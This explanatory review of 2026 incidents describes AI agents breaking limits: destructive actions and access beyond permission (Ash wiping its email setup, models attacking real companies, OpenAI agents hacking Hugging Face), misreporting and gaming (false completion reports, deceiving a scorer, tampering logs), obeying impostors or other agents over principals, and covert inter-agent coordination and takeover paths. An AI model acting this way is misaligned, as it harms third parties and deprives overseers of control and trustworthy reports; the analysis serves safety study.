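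Longer runs might be dangerous because an agent can lose its instructions, whatever its motives. When a conversation grows too long, the software running the agent may replace it with a summary that leaves out a rule such as "do not publish without approval". *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes a test that compares shortened conversations that keep the rules with ones that lose them, while the task, tools and opportunities for harm stay the same. If restoring the rules prevents the failures, developers could make long runs safer by repeating the rules in every summary, without shortening the runs.

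A direct test of both autonomy and communication would need four versions of the same task, with or without human approval and with or without messages between agents. Suppose harmful actions occurred in 2% of runs with neither freedom, 6% with autonomy alone, 4% with communication alone and 20% with both. If the two effects added up, the rate with both would be 8%, so the other 12 percentage points would come from the combination. An experiment that tested only agents with both freedoms would find the 20% rate but could not show which freedom to restrict.

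## What happens when agents run in live settings

Most controlled experiments take place in invented companies, and models sometimes recognise them as tests. Researchers can also observe agents that have working email accounts, deal with real people and use real websites. This can reveal failures that experimenters did not think to test for. However, cases differ in so many ways that it is often hard to tell what caused a failure.

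### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial in which twenty AI researchers interacted with six agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to memory, tools, a schedule and messaging services. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an email account and its own isolated virtual machine, where it could store files and run code in a shell. The agents communicated with their owners, other people and one another on Discord, a chat platform.

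OpenClaw keeps an agent's instructions and memory in text files, which it adds to the model's input at every turn. The agents could change any of these files, including their own instructions, and had no restrictions on the tools they could use. The researchers also let untrusted people message the agents directly, which OpenClaw's security guidance advises against. The failures are therefore evidence about agents with very broad permissions, and a more careful owner could have prevented some of them.

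The agents rarely used this freedom without prompting. A "heartbeat" started each agent every 30 minutes to check for anything that needed attention, and the agents could also schedule their own tasks. But they usually asked people for detailed instructions, and one did so even after its owner told it to act autonomously. People initiated most of the agents' actions, so the trial mainly tested how agents respond to requests rather than what they do when left alone.

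### Obeying the wrong person

Each agent had an owner who controlled it, but it often carried out requests from anyone who messaged it. In one test, a researcher who did not own an agent named Ash complained to it about a lost email, said time was running out, and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash returned the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the text, Ash sent him nine unrelated emails in full.

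The agents did refuse openly suspicious requests. One would not give a stranger a Social Security number that appeared in an email, but when the stranger asked for the whole email, the agent sent it with the number included. It reacted to the wording of the request and overlooked what the email contained.

Ash could also be tricked by someone posing as its owner. When a researcher changed their display name to the owner's, Ash checked the account's permanent ID and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier attempt, and it accepted the impostor, deleted its own memory and instruction files, and handed over administrative access. An owner cannot reliably correct or stop an agent that takes orders from anyone using the owner's name. Storing the owner's permanent ID in Ash's instructions would partly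 fix the problem on Discord, but agents that work across several services may have no single ID to check.

### A disproportionate way to keep a secret

In another case, a researcher told Ash a fictional password, asked it to keep the password secret, and later asked it to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it suggested resetting its entire email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved this twice, and Ash wiped the setup and reported that the secret was gone. But the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and Ash could no longer use email. Its owner had to reinstall the software by hand.

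Ash asked the wrong person to approve this drastic step, and the owner would probably have refused. Approval requirements protect an owner only if the software sends each request to someone with the authority to decide, and here the agent chose whom to ask. Its false report would also have misled anyone who relied on it instead of checking the mailbox. Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which agents reported unfinished tasks as complete.

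### How a bad rulebook spread

One researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash stored a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text. The researcher later added "holidays" with special instructions, including one for Ash to manipulate other agents into shutting down.

The agent Ash refused to follow the new rules about half the time. The researcher reworded the instruction after each refusal, and Ash eventually complied in every case, so its refusals gave little protection against someone who could keep trying. Ash sent another agent manipulative emails and removed people from the server because their names were on a false list of banned members.

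Ash also sent the link to another agent without being asked, so a compromised document can spread through communication between agents. The recorded harm came from Ash itself, so the case doesn't show how far a bad instruction would spread.

### When agents cooperated or refused

Communication also helped the agents by giving each one information it lacked. An agent named Doug had learned to download research papers, and a researcher asked it to teach another agent, Mira. Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's machine had no browser and the website blocked its requests. Mira reported what had gone wrong, Doug suggested a different web address, and the download worked.

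Agents also resisted some attacks. One researcher asked an agent to post a fake system update containing encoded instructions. Any agent that obeyed them would have sent its identifier to an outside address and spread false information. The agent decoded the text and refused to post it. It also refused when the researcher put the instructions in an image or claimed to have switched off its safety settings.

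In a third test, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claimed to be their owner, and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the email and told each other on Discord that they had spotted the trick. They then asked the owner's Discord account to confirm who it belonged to. This check would have failed if the story had been true, because the impostor would have controlled that account and could have answered. The agents' agreement also made them more confident without adding any evidence.

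Shapira and colleagues' trial was well suited to finding types of failure, but its eleven cases and five failed attacks can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users would encounter such failures. The researchers were looking for failures, did not record every unsuccessful attempt, and reworked some attacks until they succeeded. Several people failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one found the weakness.

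### How much freedom users give agents

Company records cover far more of agents' ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, the company's coding agent, as well as agents that customers built on its models. It measures the length of each Claude Code turn, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

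This increase was steady and did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that better models were not the only cause, and that users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it larger tasks. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled. Time is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model can do more in the same time.

New users let Claude Code run without any manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks people move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the start. Most interruptions had little to do with danger. In one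 sample, 32% supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17% occurred because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

Claude Code provided some oversight itself by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Stopping is useful only if an agent recognises when it needs help, which Ash often failed to do.

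Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls (actions such as running a command or sending a message) made by customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, with the share falling from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. About 8,000 calls, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible. The published averages do not show how many of these went ahead without human involvement.

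Anthropic could not see whole runs of customers' agents or any review elsewhere in the customers' systems, so oversight could be higher than measured. Some of the riskiest actions were probably simulated. The figures also predate the company's decision to replace most approvals in Claude Code with an automated check by default. They cover one company's models, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, so they are weak evidence of how closely hospitals or banks supervise their agents.

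Even rare failures matter because people use agents so much. In later research on about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool.

### Who was speaking on Moltbook

Observers can mistake behaviour that a human prompted for behaviour that agents started on their own. During the *Agents of Chaos* trial, an owner shut down an agent that seemed stuck in an endless conversation with another agent. It later turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

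The same confusion occurred on a much larger scale with Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Within days, agents had debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion based on crustaceans, and posted manifestos calling humanity obsolete. Many people took these posts as evidence that the agents were developing goals and a culture of their own.

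The site had about 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers found that roughly 17,000 human accounts controlled them, an average of 88 agents per account. A flaw also let people post directly as any agent. Most of the agents were inactive. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counts about 185,000 that posted or commented between January and early October, or 12% of the total.

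Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents were acting without direct prompting. OpenClaw agents on Moltbook typically checked the site at regular intervals of four hours or more, whereas a person can tell an agent to post at any moment. Li therefore calculated, for each account,

variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap.

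For example, an agent that posts every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. With a standard deviation of eight hours, it would score 2. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counted as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li counted as human-influenced. The rest were unclear. Li also traced six of the best-known episodes, including the religion and the manifestos, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

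A 44-hour shutdown partly tested this method. When the site reopened, owners had to log their agents in again, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. This suggests that irregular accounts had more attentive owners, but it does not show that those owners had prompted particular posts. Two other possible signs of human influence, promotional content and characteristics of the owner's Twitter account, were not significantly related to timing. Li thinks these signs capture different kinds of influence, but they do not support the classification either. The 54.8% figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

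Regular timing does not prove independence either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent could post a hostile manifesto on schedule because its owner gave it a hostile personality. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that new hard limits in the agents' instructions changed their behaviour overnight, although the agents largely ignored softer guidance. Their flattering tone and similar vocabulary did not change, which suggests these habits came from the underlying models.

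The agents influenced one another to some extent. *MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 agents over a month, found that hostile posts early in a discussion led to more conflict in later replies, but the agents rarely escalated these conflicts and tended to stop responding. Conversations were also shallow. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, which left little opportunity for the long exchanges that a shared plan would require.

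Moltbook therefore offers some evidence that people can easily reach many agents through an open network, but poor evidence that groups of agents develop hostile goals. Four accounts produced 32% of all comments in the period Li studied, until the site intervened and their share fell to 0.5%. Li also cites an analysis that found hidden instructions aimed at other agents in 2.6% of content. If an agent that reads such a post also has access to its owner's email and files, the damage could extend well beyond the site.

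### Test agents that attacked real organisations

The intrusions that AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 happened during the companies' own evaluations, not while customers were using their agents (Osmonbekov, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, 2026). After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests and reported what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

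The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but an error in the setup, which it ran with a testing company called Irregular, had left the connection open. The models were also not told which systems they were allowed to attack.

| Model | What it did | What it did when the target looked real |
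|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from a security company | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation, and continued |
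| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because it had given the models false information about their surroundings. It withdrew that judgement in September after a fuller investigation, which also covered a fourth incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to two kinds of misalignment: the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they were willing to risk harm to complete the task.

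Researchers reran the models from points partway through the original records. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

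In July, Anthropic had cited the one apparent success, in which the research model stopped the attack, as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models. But the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck.

These incidents involved no communication between agents. In each run, one agent worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Mythos 5 needed an email account to publish its package, so it tried to get a phone number, then looked for money to pay for one. This resource-seeking is a small-scale example of the instrumental reasoning Bostrom describes, but it is not evidence of a drive to survive or gain lasting power.

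Anthropic says that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated, and that safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three listed in the table. But a monitor that relies on an agent's own account can repeat the agent's mistakes. A newer monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated.

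Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers had given it internet access deliberately rather than by accident. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, some of them on US government websites. In one case, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and in another it submitted a sensitive form that it should not have. Anthropic says these actions had minimal real-world effect.

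Meta disclosed a similar intrusion on 5 August. A spokesperson said that a setup error by Irregular had given a model internet access, and that the model had exploited a security flaw in another company's systems (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and questioned whether Meta's containment and monitoring were adequate. Because Irregular worked on both companies' tests, the Meta and Anthropic cases are not fully independent. They show that models from two developers will attack real systems under such conditions, but one contractor's errors may explain why the conditions arose at both.

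### Counting failures and finding causes

To calculate a failure rate, researchers need a count of all the runs in which the failure could have happened, and the result can vary greatly with what they count. In July, Anthropic had found six runs with intrusions among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. By September, it had found seven among roughly 481 million records, or about one in 69 million. The apparent rate fell almost 3,000-fold, but most of the added records came from other kinds of work, in which an intrusion was much less likely.

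Neither figure measures how likely a model is to attack once it is in such a situation. To estimate that, Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Before doing harm, the newer models always stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so their rate in a real situation could be quite different.

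Failures also go uncounted when nobody notices them. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth case, from January, and the company found it only in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A company that never searches its records will have fewer incidents to report, so the number of disclosures is a poor way to compare companies' safety.

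To find causes, researchers need controlled comparisons, such as Anthropic's reruns with different evidence. They could study communication in the same way. For example, they could send Doug and Mira the false email again but prevent them from reading each other's replies, which would show whether their messages contributed to the mistake.

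## What the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident showed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, whereas each of Anthropic's intrusions involved one agent working alone. The agents coordinated the attack on a message board that OpenAI had not meant them to have. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, describe it as the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation from start to finish on their own. The attack is the most detailed evidence so far of what can happen when agents run unsupervised for long periods and can communicate with each other.

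Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI published a technical report and a summary called *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

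### Warning signs from May to July

The agents began leaving each other messages in training, two months before the attack. On 12 May, an agent needed a file it could not reach and reasoned that another agent might have it. OpenAI had not given these agents a way to communicate, but they shared a service for downloading software packages, and the agent left a note there. Other agents found such notes the next day and started writing their own.

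By late May, a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a cybersecurity test in which agents were again using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' heavy use crashed the service, and investigators discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it.

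OpenAI fixed the flaw the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. It resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance.

### Impossible tasks and a shared message board

The test, called ExploitGym, was a capture-the-flag exercise like Anthropic's, but each agent had to use a specified security flaw in software to retrieve the hidden text, or "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days, and intended each to work alone. It switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents that joined the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained, among other things, to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The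 rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some tasks were impossible by mistake because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag. The test's creators estimated the share at 30–40%. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task.

On 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task could not be done. It had noticed other agents using the same service and left a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents, at most about 6% of those OpenAI had launched, had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

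Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flags. But some had read the research paper describing the test and came to believe that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. These agents spent days looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

### How the agents organised themselves

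About ten hours after the board opened, another agent arrived with the same impossible task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 gave it detailed notes, and the new agent became the board's main coordinator. It sent other agents hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Most of its assignments were about ways to mislead the scorer.

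Agents that accepted an assignment often delegated parts of it to others. Wijk and colleagues traced the assignments of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work that led back to the coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. The coordinator had wide influence, but other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, and the coordinator sent only some of the assignments for it.

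The agents also developed rules for working together. They could declare a "hold" on shared equipment, name an "owner" for a project, or veto a plan. For example, one agent asked the board whether to email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first dropped the idea.

These rules often failed. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when nobody replied. Others ignored requests to pause and disrupted one another's work. Anyone could also post under any name, and a similar weakness let an impostor take over Ash in the *Agents of Chaos* trial. At least 19 agents adopted cryptographic signatures to prove who they were, but at least one appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

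Some agents risked their own tasks to get information for the others. Certain experiments could reveal how scoring worked but were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them, or end its run. The coordinator assigned long-running agents to recruit volunteers from agents with little budget left. One volunteer announced its experiment and never reported back, and other agents then warned everyone not to repeat it. Another promised to take part but then tried to delay. A recruiter told this agent that it could no longer score anyway and that the result would "save hundreds", and the agent seems to have run the experiment.

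Wijk and colleagues describe this behaviour as altruistic, but many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose because they had already seen the correct flag and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it. One agent with a large remaining budget reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero", which made a sacrifice rational. Another agent, which still expected to pass, cancelled its own experiment minutes before submitting because the risk to its task was too high.

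This explanation does not account for all of the agents' behavior. Agents freely shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some wrote that they wanted to help their "peers" or the "collective". Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents using others' work without contributing. OpenAI had trained the internal model to work with other agents, so the agents may have carried this habit into a setting where OpenAI did not want it.

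### The attack and its discovery

The attack grew out of the search for information about the scorer. Agents thought that Hugging Face might host useful records of earlier attempts at such tests. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face login credentials that had leaked online and posted them on the board. The next morning, the same agent found a way to read private data on the company's servers, and another agent confirmed that it worked.

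Hundreds of agents then abandoned other projects to join in. Of the 533 agents active on the board during this period, the share taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90%. That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on one of the servers. It began to coordinate the others, which divided the work into specialised roles. By 13 July, agents had run commands on 41 servers, obtained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

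Many of the agents, including JAN183411, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended the agents' runs but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

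OpenAI did not notice until 19 July, 11 days after PHASEONE10841's first message. By then, agents had turned to OpenAI's own research systems and gained administrator access to a computing cluster. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and disclosed the incident the next day. Its staff shut down the message board within hours, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and stopped using the internal model by 25 July. So people could stop the agents once they knew what was happening, but they did not know for most of the incident.

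### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Wijk and colleagues used AI to label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain credentials or infrastructure that agents could share | 66 |
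| To explore whatever they might find | 44 |
| Because another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To restart the software they were supposed to exploit | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

About 60% of these agents acted mainly because of the scorer, and about 30% mainly to find solutions or other attempts. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more, but it also says that most agents already had the correct flag and kept going because they thought it would not be enough. A solution would have been useful to such agents mainly for satisfying the scorer, so Wijk and colleagues' explanation fits better.

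The agents' interest in credentials and infrastructure resembles the instrumental goals that Bostrom describes. Some sought access because it might be useful later, without a clear idea of how. Their final goal was still to pass a test, and neither account contains evidence that they wanted to survive or gain lasting power. If the test were rerun with agents that knew the scorer checked only the flag, and they simply submitted it, that would strongly support the view that the scorer was their motive.

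The agents usually recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One noted that it was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents refused, including one that saw others breaking into Hugging Face and called this "clearly unethical". But none tried to alert a person. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to reach anyone.

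### What autonomy contributed

Agents did not need to communicate to start breaking rules. On 8 May, before the first message board existed, an agent with a spreadsheet task could not open the files it needed. After a long search for a solution, it tried and failed to get round the block on internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make this task impossible either.

Training had reinforced some of this behaviour. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the internal model, it found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them for shortcuts. This sometimes earned them a reward, which is a form of reward hacking.

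Longer runs gave agents more time to cause harm. OpenAI found that agents that used more reasoning tokens were more likely to take part in the message board. This suggests that persistent agents turn to less acceptable methods once the acceptable ones have failed. But longer runs also give agents more chances to come across the board, which could explain part of the pattern. An agent with a 1% chance of finding the board in any given hour has about a 10% chance of finding it in 10 hours and about a 50% chance in three days, even if it never becomes more willing to break rules. Agents with impossible tasks also tend to run for longer, because they can't finish by succeeding. OpenAI's figures do not separate these explanations.

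The agents also worked without the limits that OpenAI places on its products. When OpenAI later repeated the test with its production instructions and software, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI found that an automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. OpenAI's current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

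These results come from OpenAI, whose own safeguards were in question and which already knew what to look for when it improved its monitoring. Some are also preliminary. Even so, they suggest that OpenAI could have prevented much of the harm by supervising the agents more closely, without first finding every channel they might use to communicate.

### What communication made possible

Communication let hundreds of agents use what one had discovered. The agent that found the login credentials posted them, and others built on them. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For example, when a risky experiment ends one agent's run, the rest of the group can learn from it and continue, whereas an agent working alone cannot.

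The agents also left behind work that later agents could use, so a series of shorter runs in effect acted like one long run. PHASEONE10841 left its notes for an agent with more time. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used it to regain administrator access.

Messages also affected what agents were willing to do. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI lists adopting other agents' goals as one of four kinds of misalignment that contributed to the incident. Messages could also spread restraint, as with the veto on emailing a dataset's owner, but this was much rarer.

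The board helped investigators by leaving about 1.2 million entries to study, most of them fragments of files. In early July, the volume of agents' activity on the shared service had also caused the crash that led OpenAI to investigate. Agents that communicated less might have been harder to detect.

Nobody has run the same test with the same budgets both with and without a working message board, which would measure how much communication added. OpenAI's rebuild of the service in early July is a partial substitute for that comparison. It erased the old board, but agents had a new one about two days later, so they still tended to send messages after the old ones were gone. The evidence suggests that persistence, impossible tasks and weak supervision led agents to start breaking rules, and that communication explains much of the attack's scale and reach.

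### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI limited their work to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all of their data began on 7 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

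OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

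The data were extensive but incomplete. The transcripts covered a little over 90% of agents' activity on the main board, and agents also used other channels. Agents tampered with some records. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, while OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use.

The investigation's greatest weakness is that AI did much of the analysis. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. The investigators warn that this could make the attackers' motives look better, or their coordination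 more impressive, than they were. They also could not rule out that the analysis agents had deliberately deceived them.

The message count and the attack itself are more reliable findings than the table of motives. The investigators could count the messages in a record, and Hugging Face detected the attack independently. The table depends on AI-written labels that the investigators did not have time to check in detail. OpenAI's report is not fully independent confirmation, because the company supplied the investigators' data and drew on their findings.

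Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes another case of unauthorised communication, separate from the July attack, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. This became public only in September, although OpenAI had apparently known about it for months. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) gives a figure of more than 18,000 messages.

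### A warning shot

Cotra has called the incident a major warning shot and thinks it may be the last one this clear. Writing in a personal capacity, she said she had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately and were looking for answers. She was surprised by how extensively the agents cooperated, how readily they helped one another, and how much effort they put into deceiving the scorer. She judged the incident to be more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover.

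This is Cotra's judgement of how far agents' behaviour has moved, not a 50% probability of takeover. She describes a possible path in which agents would first set up a "rogue deployment", running inside an AI company without its staff knowing. They would then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents would gain control of its AI development, and governments might by then depend on the same systems. In late August, she thought agents would probably be able to take the first step within six months, by about the end of February 2027.

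The incident shows that agents can cooperate on a large scale, pass on a project and regain access after people have removed it, but it provides much less evidence that they would hide from people for long. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to avoid human detection, and the agents' activity was conspicuous and even crashed a service. Cotra agrees that the agents were not trying hard to hide, but thinks they easily could have hidden if people, rather than an automated scorer, had been the obstacle. That is possible, but misleading people for months while those people improve their monitoring is much harder than anything the agents achieved in July.

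OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot", but in a narrower sense. It concludes that highly capable agents can now evade technical controls and take dangerous actions when safeguards are inadequate. The evidence directly supports this conclusion, which does not depend on forecasts about later models.

### The United Nations panel's assessment

In September, the United Nations published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the 40 experts of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The brief presents the incident as one of the clearest real-world warnings of one route to loss of control, but gives no probability or date for a severe case. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will remain controllable.

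Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it came together in a real system. These three conditions closely match those for active loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but an event can meet all three without being severe. On Stix and colleagues' scale, the incident looks like a "deviation", since people contained it within weeks and the known damage appears to be far below $1.4 billion.

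Whether the incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The panel's brief uses the term for situations in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. For several days in July, OpenAI was not reliably constraining its agents, so it arguably qualifies. It does not qualify under the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, because OpenAI had a clear way to regain control and used it.

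### A security failure, and the word "rogue"

Other critics think talk of misalignment draws attention away from OpenAI. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the system did what OpenAI built it to do. In their view, harmful shortcuts were the logical result because the agents had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and few enforced limits. They would rather hold companies liable than base policy on a disputed risk of catastrophe.

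The evidence supports much of this criticism. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI says it should have responded faster to some early signals. The UN panel also says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity was neglected, so it disagrees with its critics less than the title of their article suggests.

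Poor security made the attack possible, but it doesn't explain why the agents attempted it. An agent that reported its task as impossible and stopped would have done no harm in the same environment. Some agents refused to join, so the environment did not fully determine what they did. OpenAI had told the agents that only the specified flaw counted, so the attack was not what their developers intended, even if training had encouraged it. That is misalignment in the ordinary technical sense, though OpenAI was still responsible for the training and the security.

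Tucker and colleagues also object to treating agents' written reasoning as evidence of humanlike motives. They criticise the UN brief for describing agents as "willingly" risking their reward for the group, even though it says elsewhere that words such as "goal" do not imply a humanlike mind. They say the agents' text reflects only what is plausible given the training data and the input. Techdirt similarly objects to the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures the important issues. It is still concerned about the incidents, and its article covers researchers' calls to slow AI development.

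The objection is a good reason to be careful with the table of motives and with words such as "altruism" and "sacrifice", but it applies less to the record of what the agents did. One agent posted stolen credentials and others used them, whatever their reasoning meant. "Rogue" is a poor description mainly because it suggests that the agents had turned against OpenAI, when they were trying to score well on a test OpenAI had given them.

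## How official and laboratory risk assessments combine the evidence

A risk assessment uses theory, experiments and incidents to judge how likely an AI system is to cause serious harm. AI companies assess their own models, METR assesses them from outside, and international groups of scientists write assessments for governments. Most of these assessments address the same four questions. Could the system cause the harm? Does it tend to behave in ways that would cause that harm? Does its deployment give it the opportunity? Would people notice in time and recover?

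### Four questions

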